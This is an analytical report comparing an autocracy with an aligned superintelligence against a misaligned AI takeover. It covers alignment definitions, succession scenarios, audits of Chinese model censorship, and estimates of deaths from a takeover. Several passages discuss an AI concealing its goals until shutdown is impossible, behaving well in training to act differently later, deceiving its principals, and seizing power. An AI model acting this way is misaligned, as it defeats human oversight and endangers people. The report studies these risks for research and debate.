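# An Autocracy with Aligned Superintelligence Compared with a Misaligned AI Takeover

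## The two outcomes and how they can be compared

Several companies and governments are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One outcome people fear is that an authoritarian state gets a superintelligence that does what the state wants, giving it more power than any government has ever held. Another is that a superintelligence with goals nobody chose takes control of the world from people, perhaps killing all of them. People who fear both outcomes disagree about which is worse.

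People usually pose the question as a comparison between countries. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would be worse in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party than in those of the US government. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each, and saw no obvious reason to favor either. Tomás B. doubted that AGI would serve any great power's interests, but assumed it would for the sake of argument. Dropping that assumption raises a second comparison, between AI that an authoritarian state controls and AI that no human controls, and the answer does not depend on how well the US government would behave.

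Arguments about whether to race towards superintelligence or slow down rely on this comparison. Someone who thinks a rival's autocracy would be worse than extinction may accept a large risk of losing control of AI to build superintelligence first, while someone who thinks it would be tolerable has much less reason to take that risk.

### Alignment, and whom the AI serves

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, when the AI is trying to do what H wants it to do. This property, usually called intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives and not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned if H in fact prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, so it can help its operator do something terrible and remain perfectly aligned.

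Whether an AI counts as aligned depends on who H is. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described intent alignment as an AI trying to do what "we" want, and gave as a stereotypical bad case an AI that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. A superintelligence that faithfully helps a tyrant starve a province is misaligned if "we" means humanity, but aligned if H is the tyrant. The definition with a named operator is more useful here because it distinguishes the two feared outcomes. An autocrat-aligned AI is a superintelligence that tries to do what an authoritarian ruler, party or state wants, while a misaligned AI has goals its makers did not intend.

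AI developers call H the principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it does not take orders from them. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. The principal of an autocrat-aligned superintelligence might be one man, a committee or an office, and nobody else on Earth would be a principal. How much everyone else's interests counted would depend on the principal, and on whether the AI served the principal's orders, ideology or deeper values.

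### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, home to 74 per cent of the world's population. The count includes both "electoral autocracies", such as India and Russia, and "closed autocracies", the least democratic of their four categories, such as China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia. Countries also move between categories. By their classification, the United States went from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy in 2025.

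We can learn little about what it is like to live under a regime from its elections alone. Linz and Stepan's *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes* compares regimes on four dimensions: pluralism, ideology, mobilization and leadership. An authoritarian regime tolerates a little political pluralism and often a good deal of social and economic pluralism, much of it older than the regime. It has a recognisable mentality but no elaborate ideology. It mostly leaves people alone if they stay out of politics, and its leader follows norms that are poorly defined but fairly predictable. A totalitarian regime has eliminated almost all independent organisations. It has a guiding ideology that promises a utopia, forces people to join its own organisations, and discourages private life. Its leader's power has no defined limits, so even the elite cannot feel safe.

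Linz and Stepan added a "post-totalitarian" type because Soviet-type states after Stalin fitted neither the totalitarian nor the authoritarian type. In Hungary between 1982 and 1988, critics published underground journals, but the party's leading role was not open to challenge. The Czechoslovak regime tolerated some critics after 1977 but kept nearly all its other controls until 1989. A totalitarian state can therefore loosen its control considerably and remain an autocracy. A citizen might well care more about that loosening than about the lack of elections, since much of what makes authoritarian rule bearable is what the state leaves uncontrolled.

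### Three cases on each side

"An autocracy with aligned superintelligence" covers at least three futures. In a mild autocracy, the rulers forbid any challenge to their power but spread the wealth widely and otherwise let people live more or less as they please. A repressive but prosperous autocracy also makes its subjects rich and healthy, but it polices what they say and believe and treats minorities harshly. A cruel autocracy inflicts suffering on a large scale, out of hatred or indifference. Its victims could be prisoners, a despised people, or digital minds, which are beings that run on computers and may be conscious.

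Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different cases. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, tentatively expected fairly high average welfare under the Party and perhaps somewhat more personal freedom than China allows today, which is somewhere between the first two cases. OscarD thought this future would still miss most of the value it could have, because it would lack the open argument that moral progress needs. Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, was torn but possibly slightly preferred the Chinese-led future, despite a family history with the Party. This was partly because the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West. Both were comparing China with the West, not with a world that AI had taken over.

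Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. The definition excludes a group of humans using AI to seize power from everyone else. That would be a route to an autocrat-aligned AI, and it could start inside a democracy.

A misaligned takeover might end in extinction and leave nothing of value. Machines could go on building things across the galaxy for a billion years, but this would have no value if there were nobody for whom it went well or badly. Extinction might instead be followed by an AI civilisation that is valuable in its own right. MacAskill (2025) treats both extinction and misaligned takeover as futures of roughly zero value in *Better Futures*, but he grants in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could be close to the best possible if the systems arrived at the right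 moral view and wanted to act on it. The estimate of roughly zero therefore depends on an assumption about what the AI successors would be like.

In the remaining case, humans survive without power. Bales distinguishes three things this could mean. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer have a say in where civilisation goes, though their daily lives could still be pleasant.

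By this definition, humanity under a dictator is not disenfranchised, because one human's whims still steer civilisation. A farmer with no access to the dictator might see little difference between this and disenfranchisement. Bales remarks in a note that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. The comparison therefore depends on whether it matters that some human is in charge when it is not you or anyone you could influence, and on what that human would do.

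Comparing the three cases of one outcome with the three cases of the other gives nine pairings, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to all of them. Hardly anyone would prefer an empty universe to a mild autocracy, but plenty of people would prefer an empty universe to a cruel autocracy that lasted for ever.

### A scale from emptiness to the best future

Scoring futures numerically makes it easier to see where people disagree. A score of 0 means a universe without sentient life, 1 means the best achievable future, and a negative score means a future worse than having no sentient life.

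This report uses gambles to define the scores between 0 and 1, as does *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. A future's score is the chance of the best future, with an empty universe as the alternative, that would be exactly as good as having that future for certain. For example, a future that is as good as a 20 per cent chance of the best future scores 0.2, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Moorhouse and MacAskill put near-term human extinction at the bottom of their scale. The zero used here, an empty universe, is slightly different and allows human extinction to score above 0 if a worthwhile AI civilisation follows.

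Negative scores can also be defined with gambles. Suppose a person would choose emptiness over a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of some horrible future and a 99 per cent chance of the best one. If the horrible future scores −w, the gamble is worth 0.99 − 0.01w, which is below zero only when w is more than 99, so that person scores the horrible future below −99. The best future scores 1 by definition, but scores have no lower limit, so a small chance of a cruel autocracy can outweigh a large chance of a comfortable one.

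A future with a low positive score can still contain much that is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and nature restored. They think even this might achieve only a small part of what is possible, since a galaxy full of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to one solar system. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against taking "near zero" to mean "barren", because the joy and freedom in such a world would be entirely real. The same caution applies to an autocracy that scores 0.05. MacAskill expects the future to be less than a tenth as good as it could be even if humanity survives, so such a low score would not by itself show that autocracy was the cause.

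Forethought offers a toy model of why scores would bunch so low. In it, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. One bad flaw, such as the mistreatment of digital minds, makes the total low even if every other factor is high. This result depends on multiplying the factors, and someone who instead adds up the good things in a society will get higher scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. If it is right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to many seemingly wonderful futures, even if those were guaranteed. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they would score a comfortable autocracy well above 0.05.

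The comparison would be much simpler under what Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy, the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. Each of the six cases would then belong at one end or the other. But a mild autocracy does not fit well at either end, at least for anyone who would refuse the bet above. Some moral views also do not allow quantities of value at all, and on those views only the order of the outcomes is meaningful.

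### How good and how likely

An outcome's score measures how good it would be if it happened, not how likely it is, though people often confuse the two. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2025, one commenter said that people who fear a Chinese victory mostly mean that the far future would be less valuable, not that AI takeover would become more likely. Another had heard the same person give each of those reasons on different occasions. A third attributed about two fifths of the badness to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse future if no takeover happened, and added that a Chinese win would probably mean the race had been close, which is dangerous whoever wins.

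Jackson Wagner made the same distinction in the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. Wagner argued that one has to ask whether a nation's labs are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one.

People who score the outcomes identically can still disagree about whether to race. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both give a misaligned takeover a score of 0, a rival's autocracy with aligned superintelligence 0.1, and a future that avoids both 0.5. They also agree that if their country slows down, there is a 30 per cent chance of the autocracy and a 10 per cent chance of a takeover. Slowing down then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.33. They agree that racing would cut the chance of the autocracy to 10 per cent. Anna thinks racing would raise the chance of a takeover to 15 per cent, which gives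 it an expected score of 0.385, so she wants to race. Ben thinks it would raise that chance to 50 per cent, which gives racing an expected score of 0.21, so he wants to slow down. Because they disagree only about how much racing would raise the chance of a takeover, arguing about how bad the autocracy would be wouldn't reveal the source of their disagreement.

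## What it would mean to align a superintelligence to an authoritarian state

An AI that is "aligned to the Party" might obey whoever holds the top office, serve certain people, follow the Party's written doctrine, or pursue what the leaders would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. AIs built to these designs would behave in much the same way while one healthy leader runs everything and the doctrine matches his views, but their behavior would diverge when he died or the doctrine changed.

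Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with. It could follow a person's instructions, what the person meant by them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, or the preferences the person would have if rational and informed. It could also promote the person's interests, or act on values by doing what an individual or society defines as morally right. Gabriel mostly discusses one person with one AI, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to assume a single operator. A ruling party has many members, so each option also needs a rule for whose instructions, preferences or values count.

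### Offices, people, doctrines and reflection

Most people probably picture an AI aligned to an authoritarian state as one that obeys whoever holds a particular office, such as general secretary. It carries out the general secretary's orders, interpreting them sensibly rather than literally. When he dies, it waits for his successor and obeys him just as faithfully, even helping him abandon the old doctrine if he chooses to. But software cannot directly observe who holds an office. It has to rely on a password, a voice, a signature or a list of authorised people, and somebody has to maintain the list. The chain of command, which sets out who may give the AI orders and whose orders override whose, therefore needs a rule for how it can be changed, and anyone who controls that rule may control the state.

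An AI that serves a particular ruler faces a different problem when he dies. It could shut down, which would be a disaster for a country that had come to depend on it. It could transfer its loyalty to an heir he had named. Or it could go on pursuing his wishes forever, though he could no longer change his mind. Studying his past behaviour would not settle what he wanted. As Gabriel points out, many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about situations that seldom arise. A ruler's death is one of those situations, and he may have spent years refusing to pick an heir because an heir is also a rival.

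An AI that follows a written doctrine would carry on as before when the leader died, but it would have more trouble with reform. China's Communist Party condemned private business under Mao and was encouraging it within about a decade of his death. A superintelligence aligned in 1975 to the doctrine of the day might have treated the reformers as traitors. The designers could tell it to follow whatever the current doctrine is, but then it would be obeying the people who edit the text. It might also apply the doctrine more strictly than the rulers do, for example by confiscating officials' villas if the doctrine requires them to live modestly.

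The remaining design, an AI that pursues what the rulers would want after reflection, could in principle keep working after a ruler dies or the doctrine changes. It would need a good enough model of the dead ruler to work out what he would have come to think, and it would revise the doctrine when it concluded that better-informed rulers would do so. Reflection might not make rulers kinder. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason well and still want to harm others. In practice, few dictators would accept an AI that might override their actual orders because of what they would supposedly want after reflection.

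A state could combine these designs, for instance by having the AI obey an office within limits that a doctrine sets. Gabriel favours this general kind of mixture, with some direction from the principal and some fixed constraints. The designers would still have to decide which part takes precedence when the two conflict.

### A succession dispute

In a hypothetical case, a leader dies without publicly naming an heir, and seven members of the ruling committee survive him. Four order the superintelligence to recognise the premier, Lin, as leader. Two order it to freeze all appointments until a party congress can meet. The seventh, Gao, who runs the security services, says the dead leader privately chose him and orders the superintelligence to arrest the other six.

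If the AI obeys the office, the rule for a vacancy determines whom it obeys next. If a majority of the committee can act for the leader, Lin takes over and Gao is probably arrested by evening. If only a congress can choose a leader, the AI obeys the two who want to wait. If the designers tied authority to a device in the leader's safe, and Gao's men guard the house, it obeys Gao. There may also be no rule. Refusing to obey any of the seven would then favor whoever has the most armed men, because the AI normally runs the police and would be standing aside.

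An AI that serves the seven as people has to weigh their wishes against each other. Equal weights favour Lin, but weighting by how badly each person wants to win might favour Gao, who expects to be shot if he loses. If the AI served only the dead leader, it may know from years of private conversation whether Gao is telling the truth. It could then install Gao against the wishes of the other six, on evidence that nobody else has seen or can check.

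With the doctrine design, each faction quotes the party charter. Lin's supporters cite the passages on collective leadership, and the two who want to wait cite those on the authority of the congress. The AI has to interpret the charter, so it acts as a supreme court that can enforce its own rulings by force. It might decide that none of the seven has a valid claim.

An AI that followed what the seven would want after calm reflection might conclude that all of them, including Gao, would prefer a safe retirement for the losers to a civil war. It would then impose a settlement that nobody had ordered. Or it might find that Lin and Gao would both still want to rule however long they thought about it, and it would again have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

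So the same dispute could end with Lin, Gao, a congress or the AI in charge, and in each case the designers could say the AI had done what they built it to do. Committee members who foresaw this would fight over the succession rule while the leader was still alive. He might well prefer to leave the rule vague, because if it were clear, everyone would know who gains from his death.

### How Chinese developers align models now

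Nobody knows how to build any of these designs reliably for a superintelligence. Chinese developers today train and filter chatbots for the more modest goal of keeping their output within political limits.

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also calls for accurate and reliable output, and Article 7 calls for truth and objectivity in training data. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. But the rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company or research institute that keeps a model to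 itself is exempt, so a superintelligence that worked only for the leadership would apparently be exempt too.

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to test compliance with these duties. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks.

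In testing, the model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses every question about China will fail. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company makes the Qwen models, were among the many organisations that helped draft the standard.

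This is a workable way to keep a chatbot within limits, but it would be a poor test of a superintelligence. A state can tolerate a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer to one hard question in ten, but it could not tolerate the same failure rate in a system that ran the army. The tests also score only what the model writes, not why it writes it. The requirement that comes closest to examining the model's internal workings is a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

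### What audits of Chinese models have found

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 prompts produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the reasoning was on topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither result occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

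Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's own. On prompts about specific events, V3's answers included words such as "fact" and "transparency" that were often missing from R1's. R1 also made more use of words common in the *People's Daily*, such as "innovation" and "enhance". The researchers saw this as a trace of propaganda, but the evidence is weak because these are ordinary words. Counting key words is also crude, since an answer can discuss a topic without repeating the words of the question.

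Some of the censorship appears to be inside the model, although a filter that the company runs on top of it could also produce a gap between reasoning and answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to smaller models trained on its output. The reasoning may not accurately show what the model knows, either. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) looks for censorship in both the reasoning and the final answers of models derived from R1.

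Later audits tested what triggers a refusal. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government, for a total of 216 prompts. Chinese-developed models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government, and they refused more often even when the purpose was to rally support for the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which removes calls to organise but leaves much criticism in place. The models were less selective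 than the human censors, though, and also refused some requests that only criticised the government.

A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues gave a weaker result. Chinese models refused more than American ones, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But the comparison included only four models from each country, and shuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment with swapped place names is much better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

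In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 19 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving benign political claims and 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points between the two, while ten models' compliance fell by less than 10. The China-critical claims came from mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents, so a filter for false claims would not explain the fall.

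*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, refused harmless political requests, as did the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It also reports that the country in question made no difference to refusals. Liu and colleagues found that it did, using matched requests that isolate the effect of the country more directly and testing mostly newer models.

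Together, the audits show that developers can make a model outwardly follow a state's line, though unevenly. They do not show that the model has adopted the state's goals. An American chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and we can infer little from its refusal about what it would do with real power. The same is true of a Chinese chatbot that changes the subject when asked about Tiananmen Square.

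*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks inside the models. It identifies a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and labels it "Chinese government alignment". It measures the feature's effect using 30 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, so it too studies what the models say about politics. To learn whether an AI was loyal to the Party, one would have to know how it acted when it had something to gain from disloyalty and believed that nobody was watching, which none of these audits tested.

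### Whether doctrine and accuracy conflict

The audits give little support to the idea that training an AI to repeat official falsehoods makes it worse at everything else. If it did, an autocracy would have to choose between a loyal superintelligence and a competent one. Qiu and colleagues detected no censorship on their 22 topics in technology and science. A model can evidently even be censored about politics and still be good at tracking it. The political scientist Victor Shih, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, called DeepSeek the most helpful model he had used for finding out what the Chinese government is doing.

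This seems to work because the training mostly changes the model's output and leaves much of its knowledge intact. Liu and colleagues tested whether refusals came from ignorance and found that models could distinguish criticism from organising even though they refused both. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) relies on the same gap between knowledge and output, using censored Chinese models to test ways of extracting facts that a model withholds.

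But most of this evidence concerns silence and evasion, and asserting a falsehood consistently is harder. A false claim about how many people died in an epidemic has to fit with hospital records, cremations and the age structure of the next census. R1's answers departed from its reasoning significantly more in some areas, including public health, than on the comparison topics. An AI that really believed the official number would give bad advice about the next epidemic.

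The obvious solution is an AI that tells the rulers the truth and gives the public the official version. Nothing in the audits suggests this is impossible, and the exemption for non-public systems would allow it. But such an AI would be practised at telling different things to different audiences, and the rulers would need to be sure they were not getting the official version too. Researchers do not yet know whether censorship training makes a model more willing to deceive its principals.

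The conflict is more serious for an AI that treats the doctrine as its goal. Political doctrines contain factual claims, for example that the party represents the interests of the people. A superintelligence might work out that this claim was false and then have to choose between the people and the party. An AI that simply obeyed an office would not face that choice, which is one reason to expect rulers to prefer obedience.

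### Would an autocracy succeed at alignment?

All of this assumes that the state can get the AI to do what the state wants. The technical problem is largely the same whether the AI serves a dictator or an elected president, and either can use published methods. But Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they like, because the way they build an AI may make some values easier to instil than others. If it is easier to train an AI to follow orders than to respect everyone's rights, a dictator who wants obedience would have an easier technical problem to solve.

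According to Shih, the Party is likely to be careful with AI because its leaders fear that a hostile actor, possibly inside the Party, will use it to take power from them. They therefore want to be able to stop it. He cites a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whose duties include science and technology. By Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to place people in agencies and companies whose job is to stop AI systems if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

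This fear is mainly about human rivals. Shih says the Party would shut AI down if, for example, it spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could deal with it. A misaligned superintelligence would probably avoid mentioning Falun Gong until the Party could no longer shut it down.

People who expect an autocracy to do worse often argue that Chinese labs do less safety research than the leading American ones. China's national standard is consistent with this, since none of its 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its developers, resists shutdown or seeks power. This is only modest evidence, because the standard is for public chatbots and a lab could run other tests privately.

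A more basic objection is that people in an authoritarian state may be afraid to report signs of misalignment. According to Shih, Xi now makes most important decisions in small groups where almost everyone ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree, and he purges officials who stall. Shih also says that the Party will accept worse public health to avoid giving scientists more independence. The early evidence of misalignment is likely to be ambiguous, perhaps a few odd passages in a model's reasoning. An engineer who reports it could halt a project that the leader cares about and turn out to be wrong. American engineers also have careers to protect, and their employers are racing each other, but they can take their concerns to a newspaper or a court with less risk of prison.

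On this evidence the Party looks more willing than most governments to stop an AI for political reasons, but less likely to learn in time of technical reasons to stop it. The ability to switch off the AI also brings back the problem of succession. In the dispute between Lin and Gao, the power to switch off the superintelligence would be as useful as control of the police. A leader who understood this would give that power to very few people and choose them for their loyalty, and they might be the people least likely to tell him that his AI was not doing what he wanted.

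## How bad a misaligned AI takeover would be

An autocracy, like a democracy, could lose power to a superintelligence it failed to align. How bad that would be depends on what the AI wanted. MacAskill's score of roughly zero assumes that the AI would want nothing of value, but not everyone accepts this. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover.

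### Whether an unintended goal would ruin the future

The best-known argument for a score near 0 is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He doesn't object to descendants who look nothing like us and enjoy things we could never understand. But he thinks we would be very unlikely to get them by accident, because a good future has several essential ingredients and losing just one could ruin it.

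Suppose an AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. An AI that valued the feeling of making a discovery, but not whether the discovery was real, would fill the universe with pleasant delusions of discovery. If it valued discoveries but not experience, it might do brilliant science with nobody to enjoy it, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice that its goal is pointless and change it. Human boredom is a quirk of our evolution, and he thinks most machines that maximise something would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found.

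These examples show that some omissions would be fatal, but not that training is likely to produce them. Yudkowsky wrote the essay years before developers began training AI on vast amounts of human writing. That training gives a model detailed knowledge of what people value, though it doesn't necessarily make the model pursue it. The harm also depends on how strongly the AI optimizes for its goal. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might behave much like a helpful one in a hospital or an office, but the difference would be enormous if it rebuilt the galaxy to maximize its own version of helpfulness.

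The same argument applies to human rulers. If a superintelligence pursued a ruler's values to that extreme, and those values differed slightly from yours, the result might be nearly worthless by your standards. Someone who thinks values are this fragile should expect little from most autocracies too. Yudkowsky's examples still leave the autocrat with some advantage, because a dictator would have basic human traits, such as boredom, that the AIs in those examples lack.

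### Whether AI successors could be worth having

Christiano has argued that an AI could be misaligned and still be a good successor to humanity. He once said that his best guess at the most important question in moral philosophy was which AIs would be good successors. He distinguishes whether an AI can suffer or enjoy its life from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. He thinks what the AI wants matters far more in the long run, because it shapes everything that comes later. If an AI filled the galaxy with machines that happened to be conscious, their lives would probably not be worth much, since nobody would be trying to make them go well.

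His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation. When it is slightly less advanced than ours, we show it the real world and hand over control. Nobody has aligned these beings with us, but they would have evolved and built a society as we did, and we could watch them first to see whether they were decent. Some readers objected that picking a civilisation because its values resemble ours is a form of alignment, but what we call it doesn't change how good the future would be. A bigger limitation of the example is that nobody chooses the successor in a misaligned takeover.

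Even a modest chance that the AI civilisation would be worthwhile can affect the comparison. For someone who thinks it has a one in ten chance of scoring 0.5 and otherwise scores 0, a takeover has an expected score of 0.05, the same as an autocracy that scores 0.05.

The score could also be negative, most obviously if the AI caused suffering on a vast scale. A less obvious harm is that an expanding AI might take stars that aliens, if there are any, would have used. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would leave the rest of the universe to them.

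### How many people would survive

A takeover might spare people even if the AI cared little about them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and has about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. His death count includes anyone the AI turns into a very different person without their informed consent. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

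Most of the danger in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. An AI with complete power that wanted to build as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If it kept people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of their brains, it might lose about a trillionth.

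An AI that cared about humans very slightly might therefore keep them alive. It might also do so for a reward from others, such as aliens it expects to meet, or distant parties with whom it trades "acausally", meaning that the two sides cannot communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has a small motive of either kind at 85 per cent. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing against other AIs. That gives a chance of roughly 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and suffices. After allowing for AIs that care more, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent.

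He thinks the rest of the chance of extinction comes from AIs that actively want to kill or remake people (about 4 percentage points) and from the struggle for control (roughly 5). An AI only a little stronger than humanity has more reason to kill during that struggle, because people could still build a rival AI or sabotage its machines.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that accepts small losses, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to share this human habit. They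 also doubted that aliens would pay for humans to live as they wish, since some aliens might prefer to have humans kept in a zoo or as a frozen copy.

Greenblatt pointed out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters answered that coup leaders need people to rule, or at least need to avoid foreign sanctions, and an AI might need neither. Greenblatt had earlier put the chance that a large fraction of humanity would die at about 25 per cent. He later became slightly less optimistic, and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than 99.

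None of these numbers is based on much data, and the disagreement about the AI's motives is unresolved. How much the numbers matter depends on what you value. If you value what happens across many galaxies, the survival of eight billion people on one planet adds almost nothing to the total, and Greenblatt thinks the future would be much less good even if everyone lived. But if you care mostly about your family and neighbours, the numbers matter a lot, because those people would have a roughly even chance of surviving a takeover, while nearly all of them would live under a mild autocracy.

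### Davidson's argument

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do so. The argument therefore applies more directly to a new dictatorship than to a ruling party that held power before AI.

Davidson first compares how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. Parents and societies try to correct this, but they can't read a child's thoughts or watch the child all day. Developers can choose an AI's training data, monitor what it does and often read its reasoning. They can also reward it for being kind and honest far more often than anyone rewards a child. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 already lived up to human moral standards better than humans do.

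Davidson doubts this will continue. Future models may get most of their later training from automatically scored tasks such as programming, which reward them for making progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with these drives might waste much of the future. He still expects it to create a good deal of value if developers also give it some training in being helpful, honest and harmless.

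He also thinks people are more likely than AIs to do evil deliberately. A human ruler may enjoy hurting enemies or want revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel, and developers would try not to train cruelty into it.

Davidson also considers AI more competent, since a superintelligence able to take over would be less likely than a person to mishandle threats or build a technology that destroys civilisation. He calls this "a very big deal", but accepts that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well. An autocrat with an aligned superintelligence would have that advice, so competence would favour the AI only if the autocrat ignored it.

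### Replies from LessWrong

Several people in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed the claim about training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. He expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment much harder. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward and leaves it free to act differently later. In that case, years of rewarding decency would select for AIs that can act decently, but would reveal little about their goals.

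Davidson doubts that AI will have truly alien goals, since he thinks humans and AIs naturally form many of the same high-level concepts. A critic replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter pointed out that humans can still understand an unintended goal like this one, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic agreed but still expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, though he said he had no strong evidence for this.

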